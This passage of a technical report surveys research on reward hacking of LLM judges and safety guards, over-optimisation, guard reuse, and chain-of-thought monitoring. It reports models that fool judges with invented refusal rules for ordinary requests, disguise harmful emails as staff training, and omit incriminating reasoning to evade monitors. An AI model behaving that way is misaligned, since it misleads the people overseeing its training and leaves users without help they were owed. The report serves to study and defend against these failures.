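If a guard wrongly passes fake bank emails that claim to be for staff training, as in the earlier example, a model trained on its verdicts may learn to put that claim in every fake email it writes. The model then earns more reward, although its emails are as harmful as before. This is reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing what the developer wanted. Most of the evidence for it comes from general-purpose judges, often on mathematics problems, where researchers can check whether an answer is correct.

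### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. For any version of the trained model, let *G* be the average reward from the guard and *T* the average reward from a perfect judge. The guard's reward is hackable if there are two versions, A and B, such that

*G*(B) > *G*(A) and *T*(B) < *T*(A)

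For example, the guard might pass 80% of A's answers, nearly all of which are safe, and 95% of B's, only 60% of which are safe. Training that maximises *G* selects B.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, if the model can behave in any way, an imperfect reward avoids this condition only when one of the two rewards is constant. Every useful but imperfect guard is therefore hackable in principle. But training may never reach B even if B exists, so, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't tell us whether the model that training produces will be good or bad.

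*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition that is closer to practice. It starts with a reward that correlates with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. Hacking occurs when training breaks that correlation and leaves the model worse than it was at the start. Guards fit this definition well, because developers test them on ordinary answers and training then moves the model away from those answers.

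The refusal collapse under Qwen's guard-only reward had a different cause. Even a perfect guard would have rewarded those refusals as safe, so a more accurate guard would not fix the problem. The collapse also meets Skalse and colleagues' definition if *T* includes helpfulness.

Random grading errors are also different, because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a case in which the grader's score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both average zero and follow a normal distribution, an answer with score *s* has an expected true score of

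*s* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the two variances are equal, an answer the grader scores 2 has a true score of 1 on average. Choosing high-scoring answers therefore still raises the true score, but by less than the grader's score. The true score can fall as the grader's score rises only if the errors depend systematically on the answer, as with the staff training claim.

A user who tries to evade a filter deliberately looks for a weakness in a fixed system, whereas in reward hacking the training algorithm reinforces whatever behavior the grader rewards.

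### Over-optimisation

Researchers had often seen models get worse when trained too long on a learned reward, but collecting enough human ratings to measure the effect carefully was too expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preference labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then trained language models to maximise the smaller models' scores.

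The true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as this later stage, where more reward from the grader means less true reward. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the true score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly the grader's flaws offset it. The true score peaks where its slope is zero, at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7, and the whole gain is gone when *d* reaches 7.4.

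Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A trained model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no faster than one with 1.2 billion, although it had less to gain.

The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a curve of the same shape for training on ranked pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. So over-optimisation is also a risk when a developer uses a guard to rank answers.

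### Reasoning judges as graders

Liu and colleagues used the same design with modern judges in the reasoning-judge study cited earlier for its computing costs. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of its scores.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81, where *ŝ* is the judge's score and *s* is the reference score. For example, a judge that gave a 7 to an answer with a reference score of 4 received a reward of 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89.

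Liu and colleagues used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Every size of non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking. Most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With a larger training judge, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later.

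With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Anyone looking only at these scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

The Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It cited an invented rule against the request, then added text that made the answer appear to have ended, followed by praise for the refusal. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its answers and found this strategy in all of them. In the example they print, the reference judge treats the invented rule as real and the refusal as correct in its reasoning, and gives the answer a score of 9.

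The judge's instructions already marked where the answer began and ended and required it to penalize any answer written to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this exact strategy, but the reference judge still didn't detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. That model made up extra requirements that its own answer met and the competing answer didn't, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if they came from the user.

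### Why agreement scores didn't predict the outcome

Before training, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 answers.

| Judge | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement (of 100) | Reference judge's view of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0 | 87.82 | Scores collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0 | 89.72 | Scores collapsed |
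| 8B, low reasoning effort | 43 | 79.88 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, medium reasoning effort | 200 | 85.99 | Better models than at low effort |
| 8B, high reasoning effort | 982 | 89.34 | High scores, earned by deceptive answers |
| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | not reported | 85.99 | Scores collapsed |
| 4B, high reasoning effort | not reported | 85.94 | High scores, earned by deceptive answers |

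The judge with rubrics received a list of criteria that the reference judge wrote for each prompt. It had the highest agreement in the table, 0.38 points above the 8B high-effort judge, but the models trained with it still hacked it. The last two judges differ by only 0.05 points, yet one led to a collapse and the other to high scores. An agreement score is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will behave as a reward.

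The 738 answers came from ordinary language models, so they probably included few attempts to deceive a judge. If one answer in 10,000 uses a trick that always fools the judge, a test of 738 answers will most likely contain no example of it. During training, each success makes the trick more common, and it may eventually appear in nearly every answer. The judge would then be wrong almost every time, even though its score on the 738 answers was accurate.

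Liu and colleagues conclude that judges need to learn from the reference judge's reasoning, since those that didn't were hacked in the usual way. A less favourable explanation for the same result is that the smaller judges may have copied the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that whatever fooled them fooled it too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes blind spots inherited from a supervising model as a general weakness of rewards from AI judges. Many reasoning guards were trained in a similar way, including GuardReasoner, which learned from GPT-4o's rationales.

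### What carries over to safety guards

Almost all of this training process applies to safety guards too. A safety guard is also a language model that reads text written by the model it grades, and GRPO reinforces answers that exploit its mistakes in the same way. Guards that read a policy at run time may be even more vulnerable to invented rules, because they have to apply one set of written rules and an answer containing another set could confuse them.

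The particular strategy carries over less well, because a plain refusal already satisfies a guard that judges only safety, and the model has no need to invent a rule. The model gains more from deception once the developer adds a helpfulness score or a penalty for refusals, because it has to appear both useful and safe. On harmful prompts, the worst outcome would be a useful, harmful answer worded so that the guard misclassifies the context as safe.

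Liu and colleagues' numbers don't apply to guards, because their judges graded general quality on a ten-point scale, whereas most guards choose among two or three verdicts on a narrower question. A well-trained guard may have fewer exploitable errors, but testing this would require training a model against a reasoning guard and having people read the model's outputs.

Some evidence concerns safety directly but does not involve guards. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple grid-based tasks in which agents receive a visible reward while researchers keep a hidden safety score. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it.

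### Predicting which loophole training will find

A judge may have many flaws that a model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to predict the first one. Training can strengthen a flawed kind of answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore calculate

exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*

where *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p* is how often the starting model produces that kind of answer, and *f* is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. The result is the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step.

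Suppose 1% of a model's answers use the staff training claim and the guard passes 80% of them. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is about 2. If the model uses another disguise in only 1 of every 1,000 answers and the guard passes 95% of those, the exposure is about 0.24. The model should exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the second disguise is more likely to fool the guard when used.

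Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, seven judges and 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim to be correct. The model almost never produced these on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they added examples to its fine-tuning data at different rates. Hacking occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The flaw the model exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six.

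The judge's accuracy did not predict hacking. One verifier was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But on hard problems, the model in training learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in only one.

Hacking occurred only on hard problems, where the model usually failed. This is because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when few others in its group are rewarded. In these runs, a wrongly accepted answer got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. With a safety guard, the equivalent risk is highest on prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully.

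A developer could apply the method to a guard by sampling a few thousand answers from the starting model, grouping them by style and having people check what the guard passed. But the method only covers styles that someone has thought to look for, and larger models may find flaws that no one has listed. It also predicts only the first flaw the model exploits. In several runs, the model later switched to a different kind of answer that the judge accepted more often.

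### The judge's ability and the gap to the trained model

Another open question is whether a judge is hard to hack because it is capable in absolute terms or because it is more capable than the model it grades. If the gap in capability matters most, a guard that works today will become easier to hack as the models it grades improve.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, favour the gap explanation. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. The reward rose while the judge's verdicts became less reliable and the model's accuracy fell. The model hacked an even weaker judge faster, but weakening the judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap, so this result fits both explanations.

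Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics with judges from several families, in 12 combinations. The judges saw no correct answer and wrote no reasoning. Wang measured the fooled fraction,

*h* = (*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀)

where *f*₀ is the judge's false-positive rate at the start and *f* is its current rate. If the rate rises from 27% to 86%, *h* is about 0.81, which means that the judge now accepts 81% of the wrong answers it would once have rejected. These are the results for the 0.5B model with judges from the Qwen2.5 family. AUC here measures how well the judge ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

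| Judge | AUC at the start | Steps until *h* reached 0.3 | *h* in steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy after 150 steps (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 3B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| 7B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |

In the most informative comparison, the 0.5B model with the 3B judge had a wider gap in the judge's favour than the 1.5B model with the 7B judge. The 3B judge lost half of its resistance 3.5 times sooner, although the gap explanation predicts that it should hold out at least as long. Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were less deeply fooled (a correlation of −0.69), while the correlation with the gap was weaker (−0.30) and could be due to chance.

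These results favour the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang says 12 combinations are too few to formally separate it from the alternatives. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the experiment hardly tested the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues. The study is also a single-author preprint, and Claude Opus 5.5 performed the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

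Wang's correlation with AUC seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that accuracy is a poor predictor, but the difference may come from the judges they used. Wang used general models without special training, and among these, models that judge ordinary answers better may also have fewer loopholes. Fine-tuning can improve accuracy on ordinary answers while opening new loopholes, as seems to have happened with Lyu and colleagues' verifier. A safety guard is a fine-tuned model, so there is more reason to be sceptical of its benchmark score.

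### Changing the grader

A larger judge usually limits hacking. It delayed hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment and reduced its extent within each model family in Wang's, but didn't prevent it in either. Size is a poor predictor of robustness across families. Wang's judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had final fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model in training never exploited a flaw in xVerify, a specialised verifier with only half a billion parameters. xVerify wrongly accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems.

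An ensemble of several judges should be harder to fool than one judge, as long as they don't share weaknesses. The same condition applies to guards combined as filters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes earlier work that reduced hacking by averaging the parameters of several reward models. Its own method trains the model against a set of plausible rewards.

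Judges do share some weaknesses. Wrong answers that fooled Wang's 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled a 3B Llama judge, but those that fooled the larger Qwen judges partly worked on the Llama judge too. Liu and colleagues' deceptive answers worked on two sizes of Qwen, gpt-oss and GPT-4.1. The strongest hacks may therefore still work against an ensemble, though none of these experiments used an ensemble of safety guards.

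Combining rewards works well against over-refusal, as Qwen's hybrid reward showed, but it gives the model a second grader to exploit. *IR³* (2026) proposes splitting a learned reward into a clean part and a part that responds to hacking. The developer would then remove the second part, subtract it as a penalty, or cap it at a fixed limit, all of which require identifying the hacking part correctly.

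Blocking a known flaw often leaves others. Lyu and colleagues repeated four training runs, automatically rejecting one kind of worthless answer in each. In two runs, they blocked the answer that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, they blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first, and the model moved to another one only 10 and 20 steps later.

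A developer can also refresh the grader by using examples of hacking to train or edit it. *HARVE* (2026) removes from a reward model's final layer the directions associated with known hacks, using a small set of examples and no retraining. This made eight reward models more robust on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers. But the benchmark is static, and Liu and colleagues found that agreement on a static test was a poor guide to what would happen in training. Wang cites more direct evidence from *AdvJudge-Zero*, where a judge hardened against certain short strings no longer showed sudden rises in false positives during GRPO. That hardening protects against short strings, but Wang's models fooled their judges with fluent solutions that contained a mistake.

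Kenton and colleagues kept the judge unchanged and added a critic, a second copy of the trained model that argues that the answer is wrong. If the answer receives a reward of *r*, the critic receives 1 − *r*, so it gains by exposing mistakes that the judge would miss. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued.

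The critic can hack the judge too. In early experiments it won nearly every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. A similar critic for a safety guard could point to the rule an answer breaks, but it might also learn to make harmless answers sound dangerous, which would push the trained model towards refusal.

### Limiting the training

The usual way to restrain a model in training is to penalize its KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like stopping training early. The model moved less far from where it started, but its true score at any given distance was no better. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the model hacked the judge with all four.

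*Correlated Proxies* recommends a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than a KL penalty when a rare behaviour becomes common. If a kind of answer goes from 40% to 60% of the model's output, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.17. If a trick goes from 0.1% to 50%, the KL divergence is 2.8, about 34 times as large, while the chi-squared divergence is 249, about 1,500 times as large. The chi-squared penalty therefore suits the typical hack, which starts out rare. *Correlated Proxies* proves a minimum improvement in true reward with this penalty, provided the training reward correlates with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour. The penalty would also discourage a rare but excellent kind of answer, such as a careful partial reply from a model that normally complies.

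Stopping early requires an independent score, because the training reward keeps rising after the true quality has peaked. Kenton and colleagues could identify the peak because mathematics problems have known answers. For most safety questions, a developer would have to rely on human reviewers or another model. Stopping early may also gain little. In Wang's 12 combinations, accuracy never rose more than 3.7 points above its starting level on average, about the size of the measurement error.

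An independent score can also fail. If Liu and colleagues had used the reference judge's score to decide when to stop training, they would have continued after the Llama model learned to deceive the judge, and its most deceptive versions would have looked the best.

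## Whether one guard should both train a model and filter its output

Filtering a model's answers with the same guard used to train it may add little protection, because training may already have removed most of the unsafe answers the guard can detect. The option is still attractive because the developer already has a working filter and can reuse it with little extra effort.

### The argument against reuse

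Training a model with a guard's reward removes the harmful answers that the guard flags. The harmful answers that remain are the ones the guard misses, so the same guard catches few of them when it runs as a filter.

Suppose a model not yet trained against the guard would give 1,000 harmful answers in a month, and the guard catches 950 of them. With the guard as a filter, 50 reach users. If the developer trains the model against the guard and training removes exactly those 950, the model still gives the other 50. The guard still misses them, so users see 50 harmful answers with or without the filter.

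Training might instead make 855 of the 950 harmless and turn the other 95 into forms the guard misses, such as the fake bank email presented as staff training. Then 145 harmful answers would reach users, almost three times as many as with filtering alone. The guard would flag none of them, so a safety test that relied on it would find no harmful answers. An independent guard that catches 80% of the 145 would leave 29.

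More generally, let *H* be the number of harmful answers before training and *r* the guard's recall on them. Let *k* be the share of flagged answers that training turns into missed ones, and *g* the share of missed answers that training happens to remove as well. With the same guard as a filter, the number reaching users is

*H*[(1 − *r*)(1 − *g*) + *rk*]

Training and filtering with one guard therefore beats filtering alone only if (1 − *r*)*g* is greater than *rk*. With 95% recall, *k* must stay below 2.6% if *g* is 0.5, and below 5.3% even if training removes every answer the guard had always missed. Higher recall lowers this limit because the guard misses fewer answers that training could remove and catches more that training could disguise.

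### How well the premises hold

Training against a guard rarely removes everything the guard flags. In the ThinkSafe experiments, Llama Guard 3 apparently both supplied the reward for the GRPO run and judged the resulting model. Even if the trained 0.6B model had refused every harmless prompt, its safety average of 37.0 implies that Llama Guard 3 still flagged an average of 16% of its answers on the three tests for harmful answers. GRPO also provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails, so the model will probably still give flagged answers to the prompts it handles worst, and reusing the guard as a filter can catch them.

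The second premise, that the remaining harm is what the guard misses, doesn't account for the possibility that training makes the model safer in general. Qwen's guard-only reward did this crudely by teaching the model to refuse almost everything in the test, which left almost no harm for any filter to miss. With the hybrid reward, one outside judge still rated more than a tenth of the answers unsafe. So the argument against reusing the guard as a filter matters most for models that people would want to use.

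The hardest quantity to estimate is how often training disguises harm. The Qwen judges in Wang's mathematics experiments came to accept at least 37% of the wrong answers they would once have rejected, far above the 2.6% limit. But they were general models with no safety training, and a specialised guard might do much better. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey of reward hacking that some disguise is likely because a reward compresses many behaviours into one score, so training does not favour a safe answer over a harmful one that scores the same.

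Once an answer passes the guard, running the guard again does little. A label-only guard gives the same text the same verdict. A reasoning guard may write a different rationale the second time, but in Na's tests a new rationale rarely changed the verdict.

A developer can make the filter more useful as a second check by changing its threshold or its input. If the reward treated borderline answers as acceptable, a stricter threshold in the filter could catch some of them. The filter could also read the user's earlier messages, which the guard did not have when it graded answers during training. Neither change helps if the guard confidently misjudges an answer regardless of context.

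### What a reused guard still catches

The strongest argument for using the same guard for both is that training covers a limited set of prompts. Users bring new topics, languages and jailbreaks, and the model may still respond to these with the obviously harmful answers that the guard was built to catch.

Suppose users also draw out 200 harmful answers on topics that training didn't cover, and training has no effect on these answers. The original guard catches 95% of them. The held-out guard, which wasn't used in training, catches 80% of the harmful answers it receives, and its errors are independent of the original guard's.

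| Arrangement | Harm reaching users, covered topics | Harm reaching users, new topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, original guard filters | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Training, no filter | 145 | 200 | 345 |
| Training, original guard filters | 145 | 10 | 155 |
| Training, held-out guard filters | 29 | 40 | 69 |
| Training, both guards filter | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| No training, both guards filter | 10 | 2 | 12 |

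The reused guard stops 190 harmful answers here, so switching it off after training would be a mistake. The held-out guard does better overall despite its lower recall because it can catch the disguised answers, and using both guards is better still.

The last row shows that, with these invented numbers, an operator who always runs both filters would let through less harm by not training against the guard. But training can give users a safe, useful answer instead of a stock message, even in products that run no filter. The result in the last row also depends on the assumption that training removes none of the harm the original guard missed.

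Reuse has practical advantages too. An operator with one guard has one model to host, one threshold to tune and one set of languages to test. When the safety policy changes, the operator doesn't have to check that two guards apply the new rule in the same way.

Consistency also matters to users. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists conflicting safety policies as one of the two main limitations of existing guards. Suppose the training guard allows general explanations of how lock-picking works, but the filter classifies them as help with burglary. The model then learns to give explanations that the filter always blocks, so users never see them. A second guard also adds its own false alarms to those of the first.

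### Choosing a held-out guard

The usual compromise is to keep one guard out of training and use it to evaluate or filter the trained model. A different name or developer isn't enough to make that guard independent of the one used in training.

- **Training data.** Two guards that learned from the same labels can repeat the same mistakes, even if their architectures differ.
- **Base model.** Guards fine-tuned from one language model may inherit the same gaps in knowledge, such as poor coverage of a language.
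- **Policy text.** If both guards read a rule with a careless exception for staff training, both may accept the fake email for that reason.

Giving the training guard and the filtering guard different policy texts makes them more independent but can make them less consistent. Developers can reduce this conflict by agreeing on which cases the policy should allow and forbid, then writing two versions of the rules and testing both on those cases. The guards then share a standard without sharing every loophole in its wording.

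Two guards can easily be related, as Qwen's own models show. A developer might train a model with the generative Qwen3Guard and filter its output with the streaming version. The two guards differ in design, but the streaming guard learned from labels that the generative guard helped to produce. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers both uses but doesn't appear to test them together, since the starting safety rates in the streaming filter's test are exactly those of Qwen3-4B before its safety training.

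The Qwen Team deliberately avoided using Qwen3Guard to judge the trained model because of the risk of "metric hack". If the model had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard, a high score from it would have reflected the exploit rather than safety. The team used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B instead. WildGuard is the more independent judge, because Qwen3-235B had helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data, but WildGuard was also more lenient. A related judge can therefore still find faults, though Qwen3-235B's part in the labelling makes it more likely to miss the same faults as Qwen3Guard.

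Liu and colleagues similarly chose gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge partly because they planned to fine-tune Qwen3 models as the training judges, and a Qwen3 reference might have been biased. But the training judges then learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores, so the training and reference judges shared labels even though their base models differed. The deceptive answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. A held-out guard therefore makes people more likely to notice a problem, but it can't guarantee that there is none. People still need to read a sample of the answers that both guards pass.

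A held-out guard can also lose its independence through use. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that the held-out guard rates safest, the choice favours versions whose faults the guard misses. This effect is weaker than that of using the guard as a reward, because the guard influences one choice among 20 versions instead of thousands of updates, but it grows with every round of selection. Adding examples that the guard flagged to the next training set has a similar effect. A developer who needs an automatic score to choose between versions could use a second guard and reserve the held-out one for the final filter.

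### Whether the grader should see the chain of thought

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought as well as an answer, and the developer has to decide whether to grade both. Qwen's reward covers both, so a safe answer after unsafe thinking earns nothing. This makes sense if users can read the thinking, as anyone who runs an open-weight model can. If a model works out a complete recipe for a poison and then declines to give it, a grader that checks only the answer would give full reward, even though the user can read the recipe in the chain of thought.

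OpenAI takes the opposite position because it uses the chain of thought as evidence about the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If a grader penalises such thoughts, the model can earn more reward either by cheating less or by no longer writing about it. OpenAI's experiments in 2025 showed that models can omit the incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave.

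For this reason, OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the judge during reinforcement learning in deliberative alignment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives guidelines on what a developer should document before continuing a large training run. The guidelines include keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

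The argument about reuse also applies to the chain of thought. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is a kind of held-out guard, and it stays independent only while no reward depends on what it reads. A filter can read the chain of thought after training without causing this problem, because its verdicts don't change the model's weights. A company that controls its own service can therefore leave the chain of thought ungraded and have a filter withhold any dangerous parts. Qwen releases its model weights and can't make anyone run a filter, so it has a better reason to grade the chain of thought, although doing so makes it less trustworthy as evidence.

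Keeping the chain of thought hidden from the grader is also hard in practice. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several failures at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. In the largest, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes.

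Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the grader receives. If 8% of all the grader's inputs contain the thinking, the chance of finding at least one in the sample is more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, that chance is at most about 1%. A more sensitive test is to change only the thinking in many stored attempts and check whether the rewards change.

OpenAI made the same kind of mistake with several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and then checked for harm. It found that the graders' access to the models' thinking had no easily measured effect on their scores and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it also repeated the training and found no effect on that measure. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, calls this moderately strong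 evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the reviewer's added concern about deploying the models.

Training could still have suppressed rare thoughts. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while average scores hardly change. The reviewer put the chance that the models had learned to suppress such thoughts at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's result is therefore reassuring about a small accident, but it doesn't show that a developer could safely grade the thinking throughout training.

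Hiding the chain of thought from the grader may not be enough to keep the chain of thought informative. Redwood Research points out that rewarding only the answer can still change the chain of thought, and that later models can pick up uninformative habits from earlier models' outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to shape their thinking on request, which suggests that they would also struggle to hide things there. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable, though they describe their measures as imperfect. The system card for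 GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

It may be possible to train a model's chain of thought without making the monitor less reliable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reward is higher when the model's chain of thought is more informative about its output, whether that output is good or bad. No monitor supplies the reward, so training doesn't directly teach the model what a monitor looks for. The paper tested three models whose chains of thought had become less informative through earlier training, including one that had learned to hide its thoughts from a monitor. The method made all three easier to monitor. In models without this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe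 responses.
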